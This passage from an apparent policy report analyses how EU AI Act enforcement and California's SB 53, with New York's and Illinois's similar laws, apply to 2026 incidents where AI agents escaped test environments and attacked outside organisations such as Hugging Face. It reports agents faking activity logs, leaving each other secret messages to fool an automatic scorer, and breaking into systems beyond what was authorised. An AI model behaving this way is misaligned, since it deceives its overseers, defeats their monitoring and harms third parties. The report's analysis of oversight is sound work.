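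The part that most directly concerns safety teams is the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside the company. A company is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if:

- a committee of its board oversees systemic risk
- named managers, such as the head of research, own the risks that their work creates
- at least one senior executive supports and monitors the risk process, and is not also in charge of research or product development
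- someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance to the board or another independent body.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must promote a healthy risk culture, which can include giving risk staff enough independence to assess models without bias. It must not retaliate against workers who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

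These provisions let a head of safety ask for a budget as a matter of legal compliance. They are weaker than Facebook's 2019 order, under which only an independent board committee could dismiss the compliance officers. A chief executive who has signed the Code can still replace a difficult risk executive with a more agreeable one. The company could also comply symbolically, by creating the post but making decisions as before.

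### Who signed

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories that August.

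A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said that non-signatories can expect more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). But the Code's deadlines and rules on risk staff don't bind Meta, which didn't sign. When a Meta model broke into another company's systems in 2026, Meta was subject only to the Act's general duty to report serious incidents, which doesn't set a deadline in days.

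### The powers since August 2026

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

The Commission can demand much more access than safety institutes get by agreement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A developer could not satisfy such a demand by offering only the public version with its safeguards intact. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators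 are doing.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as the FTC does with a consent order. Such commitments could in principle cover staffing or give a named officer a say over releases, though the Commission has yet to use them in this way.

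Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculated that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, ignoring a required measure, refusing access to a model, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for obstruction, but Article 101 applies the same 3% limit. The Commission has punished misleading answers before, fining Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving wrong information about its takeover of WhatsApp.

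For the invented company, a 5% chance of the maximum fine of $600 million justified a delay of only five and a half days. If an open investigation led managers to raise their estimate to 25%, the expected fine would be $150 million, enough to justify waiting about 27 days, nearly the whole month. If the delay the safety team advised cut the chance from 25% to 10%, it would reduce the expected fine by $90 million, or about 16 days' worth of sales.

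A European ban on the new model would cost the developer less than the maximum fine but could take effect much sooner. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the $2 billion the model would earn in a year, a six-month ban would cost $200 million.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission can ask questions and test a model without opening a formal case. Once it opens one, it investigates and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets access to the evidence and at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission then either closes the case or issues a decision, which can include a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or of the end of the conduct if it continued, and steps in the investigation restart that period.

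The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening a case if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures resemble Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT, but they cover the whole EU and could be based on a model's dangerous abilities. The power appears in the implementing regulation, but the Act does not expressly provide for interim measures against general-purpose models, so a developer facing such an order would probably argue in court that the Commission had exceeded its authority.

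Companies can appeal a fine to the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A final ruling can take years. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, is the closest guide to how quickly it might handle an AI case, leaving aside any appeal. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023, less than four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. It imposed the first fine, €120 million, two years later. At that pace, which is somewhat quicker than Ireland's GDPR inquiry into Meta's data transfers, an AI case opened in December 2026 would end in December 2028.

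### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement duties, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

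The Office has since tried to grow. Forkast, a news site, reported that the Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours stronger enforcement, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Office's spending is hard to isolate because the Office is part of a larger Commission department. One indication is a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for outside help in evaluating systemic risks. That is roughly what CAISI, the American testing unit, receives in a year, and far less than a frontier developer spends to train one model.

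Forty specialists can read safety frameworks and ask informed questions, but they would struggle to evaluate several new models a month while preparing a case that can survive in court, especially against companies that can pay them several times as much. The Office also enforces the Act's rules for many AI products, including those a developer builds on its own model.

The Office can call on outsiders for some of this work. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Hjalmar Wijk of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as a member. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an evaluator's contracts with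 developers over at least the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, but it could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best.

### Questions first

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's tests and safeguards with the company. It held these during the year before it could impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* called them "a first tool of choice" and predicted that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The Office would use its formal powers when dialogue proved insufficient.

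The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. The most direct source, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Some news reports give dates as late as the start of September, but these cannot be right for the first batch. A Commission spokesman said on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

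The requests covered safety, security, copyright and training data. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found supervision very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

The Commission did not name the recipients. It confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but not whether either was among the 30, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on the Ukrainian site Kurs. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that, according to Virkkunen, some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A company could therefore avoid the first batch of requests by talking to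 the Office early, which gives managers a reason to let their technical staff do so.

By then the test escapes were public knowledge. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission maintained in September that the Act already gave it the tools to deal with such risks, while legal experts questioned how far its powers went. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even people working at AI developers felt powerless to control the pace of change. If so, a year of binding European duties had given them little leverage.

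On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped control. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had covered security (including whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of), external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

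The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company's lawyers cannot write such answers without its safety researchers, which gives the researchers a part in discussions that senior managers care about.

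On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The reported cases concern two developers that signed the whole Code and published much about their accidents. Meta and Google confirmed their own models' break-ins only amid press reports. The Commission may be questioning Meta and Google privately. If it isn't, managers could conclude that disclosing accidents attracts investigators, which would weaken the position of safety researchers who want to publish bad results.

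### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any case will have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews doubted that the Act covered the escapes, since they happened during tests. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release.

Commission officials reply that the exemption no longer covers a test once its effects spread outside the laboratory, for instance to Hugging Face's users in the EU (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). People familiar with the planned cases also told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

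The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and breaking into a working website seems to fit that description. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant its test environment to stay offline. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from a model's development. That coverage would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission can also cite a recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret an EU law, under which developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life.

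The Commission could also get around the exemption by concentrating on models that were already products. A minority of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. Faisal reported that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an unreleased model. An exemption for tests of a model before its release does not obviously cover later tests of the same model. The Commission would still have to establish when each model went on the European market and what it did in each incident.

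Most of the known escapes also happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching duties they already had. A company could argue that a fine for something it did in July would be retroactive. The Commission could answer that the duty had already applied for nearly a year, or it could focus on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected.

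Uncertainty about whether the Act applies before a model is released is somewhat useful to safety teams, who can warn managers that the Commission may treat poor containment during testing as a breach. If a court decided that the Act applies only from release, they would lose that argument for models their company never releases, which may be its most capable.

### How Brussels learned of the escapes

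Brando Benifei complained that European lawmakers had learned of the escapes from a corporate blog, but Commission officials have said that the companies told them before telling the public. Both accounts may be true, since companies report incidents to the AI Office in confidence and the Office does not have to pass each report to Parliament.

If the officials are right, the reporting system partly worked. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after discovering it, so any earlier notice to Brussels would have fallen well within the Code's five-day deadline. But the Office would have known only what OpenAI had noticed and chosen to report. It could not see the warnings from May and June that OpenAI's staff had failed to act on.

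Outsiders also can't tell whether companies reported the other cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki forum. The Commission has an obvious interest in that case because the victim was in the EU, but the takeover may not legally count as a serious incident. The Act's definition requires serious harm to people, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

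The Office has other sources of information. Since August, people who work with developers have been able to report violations securely through its whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. EU whistleblower law now covers breaches of the AI Act, though this would help an engineer in Paris or Dublin more than one in San Francisco, whose employment contract falls under Californian law.

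In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they called for staff and tools to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company has used or whether its test results are accurate. They also urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

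### The wait for Mythos

The Commission had already learned how little it could do without formal powers. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commission spent months seeking access so that it could judge the danger to European systems. Around the beginning of June, Anthropic offered to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

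The affair led Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, to ask whether the EU had enough technical staff to enforce its rules. Virkkunen gave the staff figures in her answer and also promised that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

That solves much of the problem for a model on sale in Europe, but it may not for one that a developer has shared only with a few American companies, because the developer could argue that the duties do not apply until the model is placed on the European market. The US government may also object. If the White House asked developers to withhold models from the AI Office, as it did with British testers in September, they would have to choose between risking an EU fine and angering the government that controls their export licences.

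### Pressure from Washington and from European industry

The US government opposed these rules before they took effect. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. That August, Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation.

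The United States responded more strongly to the fine on X that December. It barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital law, from entering the country. The US trade representative also threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral AI as a possible target. Another Google fine in 2026 led to new tariff threats.

These threats did not stop the Commission from fining American companies, but they may have led to slower enforcement and smaller fines. The €120 million fine on X was small for a law that allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, although the Commission said it was proportionate to the breaches. The political pressure may ease. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the Financial Times reported that EU leaders hoped a weakened Trump would be more willing to agree on global AI rules,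 according to Uuk.

An order to withdraw a model would have more serious consequences than a fine, because it would hurt both the developer and the European companies that use the American models, including to find flaws in their own software. Developers' managers know this and will probably consider withdrawal unlikely unless a model has caused visible damage in Europe.

Pressure has also come from inside Europe. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in major parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. Four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that has since postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, to December 2027, and the rules on high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028.

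The Omnibus did not change the powers over general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more products to supervise. To abolish those powers, the Commission would have to propose a change to the law and get approval from the Parliament and a majority of member states, so they are more durable than an FTC policy that depends on one president. But a company that saw the high-risk rules delayed by more than a year might still put off hiring staff to meet an obligation it hopes Brussels will soften.

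### The case for quiet dialogue

Defenders of the Commission's approach can argue that counting fines misses most of what a supervisor does. Ireland's privacy regulator delayed Google's Bard and changed Meta's training plans without fining either company over them. Christoph makes a similar point about the Digital Services Act, under which platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission began sending questions and publishing preliminary findings. A supervisor that talks to a developer in August can get a model changed before its release in October, whereas a fine two years later can only punish past conduct.

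Dialogue may also suit safety teams better than litigation. An engineer can admit in a technical meeting that a safeguard is weak and explain how to improve it, but once the company expects a formal case, its lawyers will want to approve what the engineer says. The Commission says its dialogues help improve how developers assess and mitigate risks. It also had reason to start gently, because nobody had applied the rules before.

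Almost nobody outside these meetings can check what they achieved. No developer appears to have said publicly that the AI Office delayed a model or blocked a release. Signing the Code did not prevent the test escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had all been subject to the Act's duties for months.

Private dialogue also sets no precedents like the FTC settlements that American privacy officers relied on. A safety team in 2026 could cite only its own company's correspondence with the AI Office, and could not know whether the Office had accepted a weaker safeguard from a competitor. A published decision on how developers must contain models during tests would give every team the same ruling to cite, even if the fine was small.

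## California's SB 53: disclosure duties and the incident they missed

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies more on publication than the European AI Office, which conducts most of its supervision in private. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and follow what they publish. They must also report certain accidents to the state, and they may not punish their risk staff for warning the authorities. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

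### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. A first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to the public could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million if it spent $1 billion.

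OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and eight Californian members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the risks it addressed were hypothetical. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems, although smaller models could be just as dangerous, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described a similar criticism that the bill's computing threshold might eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently.

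Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put it into practice. An analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch". Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states.

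### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk and would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 29 days. Only a handful of models had reached that level by July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expected about 30 by 2027. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

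The enacted text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results
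- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement is made in good faith and is reasonable at the time.

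SB 53's duties on internal use avoid the uncertainty in Europe about how the rules apply to models not yet on the market. In California, a safety team assessing the risk of an unreleased model knows that a summary of its assessment will go to the state.

### A framework the company can rewrite

California can now penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, so a safety team can tell a product manager that skipping a promised test would be illegal. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can limit what it has to do by promising little in its framework.

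The company can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify the change. In principle, it could drop a requirement, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. Having to give a public reason may still deter some changes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI will have to publish and justify any material change within the same 30-day limit.

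A dispute over this duty began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the group argued that this classification required safeguards against a model deceiving or sabotaging its overseers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

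OpenAI wrote the ambiguous words in its own framework and can replace them with clearer or weaker ones, whereas American privacy officers had to predict how the FTC would read a broad standard. Lawyers can do much of this rewording. If the attorney general publicly rejected a company's convenient reading of its framework, every developer would need staff who could tell whether a planned release matched what it had published, and that could help safety teams.

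### How the penalties add up

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of the invented company's yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers have to pay it. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

Suppose the company skips a test that its framework requires, publishes a misleading summary of the new model's risks, fails to report an incident and never sends its quarterly summary. These four violations could cost it up to $4 million, less than a day's sales of the model. The attorney general would have to prove 164 violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to match the cost of the one-month delay the safety team wanted.

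SB 53 does not define what counts as a separate violation. If a court counted each day of non-compliance separately, a month could cost a company up to $30 million. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, enough to justify a delay of less than seven hours. However, the law doesn't mention daily penalties, so the company would have good grounds to contest this count.

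Managers may fear a lawsuit more than the fine, because a case about whether a company followed its framework could bring internal test results and messages into court. That would be unwelcome to a company like Anthropic, which is preparing to go public. But the risk of such a case also gives lawyers a reason to discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing.

### Protection for safety staff

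SB 53's strongest support for a safety team is in its chapter on whistleblowers. The chapter protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or retaliate against them when they do. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

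Suppose a safety researcher believes that managers are about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researcher can report this through an anonymous internal channel, which every large frontier developer must provide. The company must update the researcher monthly on its investigation and share the report at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. This gives the safety team a route to the board that the product team can't block, although a quarterly report may come too late to affect a launch next week.

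A researcher who sues the company over a dismissal must first show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. A researcher who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

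These rights are narrower than those of a European data protection officer, who can also give unwelcome advice about ordinary risks. In California, a researcher who objects that a model makes it easier to hack small businesses has to connect that worry to a catastrophe or a breach of SB 53. The law also doesn't require managers to consult the researcher before a launch.

The law protects fewer people than some campaigners wanted. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks, but SB 53 covers only employees. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Assembly amended the bill substantially on 5 September 2025. Newsom signed it little more than three weeks later. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics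 sought.

The burden of proof and the right to temporary relief would help members of a safety team in court, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their protection. It fits contractors better. Engineers who train a model but have no responsibility for its risks are in between, because California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a breach of SB 53 but may not if they report a danger that breaks no law. The on-call staff who decided on 27 June that OpenAI's test could continue may be covered employees, depending on whether responding to such alerts counts as managing the risk of a critical safety incident.

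### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

On 10 August 2026, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The reason lies in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

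| What the law counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or takes them, and this results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but far below the law's scale of harm |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
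| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputable |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but they injured nobody, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. A fall in a victim's share price would not count towards that total.

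The case for reporting the attack rests on the fourth part of the definition. According to Mission Local, the agents faked some of their activity logs and left each other secret messages. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the exemption seems not to apply because OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking, not deception.

It is harder to decide whether the agents' conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that can deceive their developer and attack a company together could plausibly do worse in future. The state could reply that these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that their success is weak evidence about an attack on the scale the law describes. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but it depends on a judgement about risk as well as on the absence of deaths.

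The developer first judges whether an incident is reportable, because the state may not know that anything has happened. A safety team could influence the decision, since it is best placed to explain what a model's deception implies about future risk. But if the company decides that the incident isn't reportable, SB 53 gives the team no regular contact at the state office to check with.

A duty to report would probably not have made the Hugging Face attack public any sooner, because OpenAI announced its models' role two days after discovering it, well within a 15-day deadline. A lower reporting threshold would have mattered more for the agents' takeover of a German wiki forum in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover that incident either, or those at Anthropic and Meta.

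Even a reportable incident can stay secret, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information. It will do so once a year, starting in January 2027. If no event in 2026 met the reporting threshold, the first edition will contain little.

### Whether SB 1047 would have caught it

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. He was running for Congress and had an interest in showing he had been right, but the bill's text supports him. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had died. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

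It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which helped sponsor SB 53, argued that SB 1047 would have led to compulsory audits and more measures against loss of control. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI's staff did not act on the warnings of May and June, but one who visited once a year could easily have missed them.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow law, telling Mission Local that the state had never meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents under SB 53. Reports of routine intrusions unrelated to a model's behaviour could overwhelm a small office, but a state can exclude those without waiting for 50 casualties. It could, for instance, require a report whenever a model breaks into an outside organisation without permission, which would have covered a handful of known cases in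 2026.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said the state had designed SB 53 so that it could update the law as threats changed. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the July incident.

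### Developers ask for more

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to amend SB 53, Constantin reported. It wanted the law to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not evade a company's internal controls.

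This new kind of incident would matter more than the extension to models in training. SB 53 already covers unreleased models that have passed the computing threshold, and its incident reports must state whether a model was in internal use. The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack because the harm was too small.

OpenAI's wording would still leave gaps. It would cover the Anthropic model that downloaded a company's user data, but perhaps not the one that uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, unless the package could also expose confidential information. It is also unclear whether the wording would cover the takeover of the German forum. A company proposing the definition of a reportable incident has some reason to prefer a narrow one, although OpenAI's is much broader than the current law's.

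SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, but Anthropic asked for a stronger sanction. In October it wrote to Newsom that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). For the invented company, a court order that kept the new model off the market for six months would cost $1 billion, as much as 1,000 maximum penalties. Managers who thought a judge might issue such an order would have a strong reason to resolve a safety team's objections before launch.

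California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since. The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. On 27 October, lawmakers questioned company executives and experts at a second hearing, where committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them.

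### Who checks the companies

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law requires no audits. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it could lawfully answer that none did. The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, must review the incident reports it receives. Unlike the European AI Office, it has no authority under SB 53 to inspect a model, question staff or demand the tests behind a company's summary.

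Attorney General Rob Bonta has more scope to investigate and has announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. California has also sued OpenAI. Although the attack was not reportable under SB 53, the law may still matter to an investigation because it requires a company's framework to describe how the company handles risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight. If OpenAI's response in May and June fell short of what it promised in its framework, that could itself be a violation.

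*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defended the law's basic approach. It argued that governments can entrench bad policy by acting too early and leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and produces evidence for later laws. But the report concluded that California needed a stronger system for evaluating models and had to ensure that the government received enough information on serious incidents. It also left open how detailed safety frameworks should be. The attorney general might be able to settle that without new legislation, since the law penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework could be too vague to qualify.

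Few people understand these laws well, and both the state and the AI companies can hire them. One of the Carnegie report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is gaining some expertise. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 and later moved to Anthropic.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supported compulsory transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing specific safeguards into a statute, but it doesn't justify SB 53's definition of an incident, which is itself a detailed rule and became outdated within a year. Transparency also depends on someone comparing what a company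 publishes with what it does, and only a few people outside the company can do that.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Both set shorter deadlines than California and raise the maximum penalty for repeated violations.

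| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
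| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it would be harder to gain time by leaving an alert uninvestigated. Safety teams would have a reason to insist on a quick answer when a monitoring tool raises an alarm, as one did at OpenAI on 27 June. But the New York and Illinois laws define an incident much as California's does, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen below their thresholds too.

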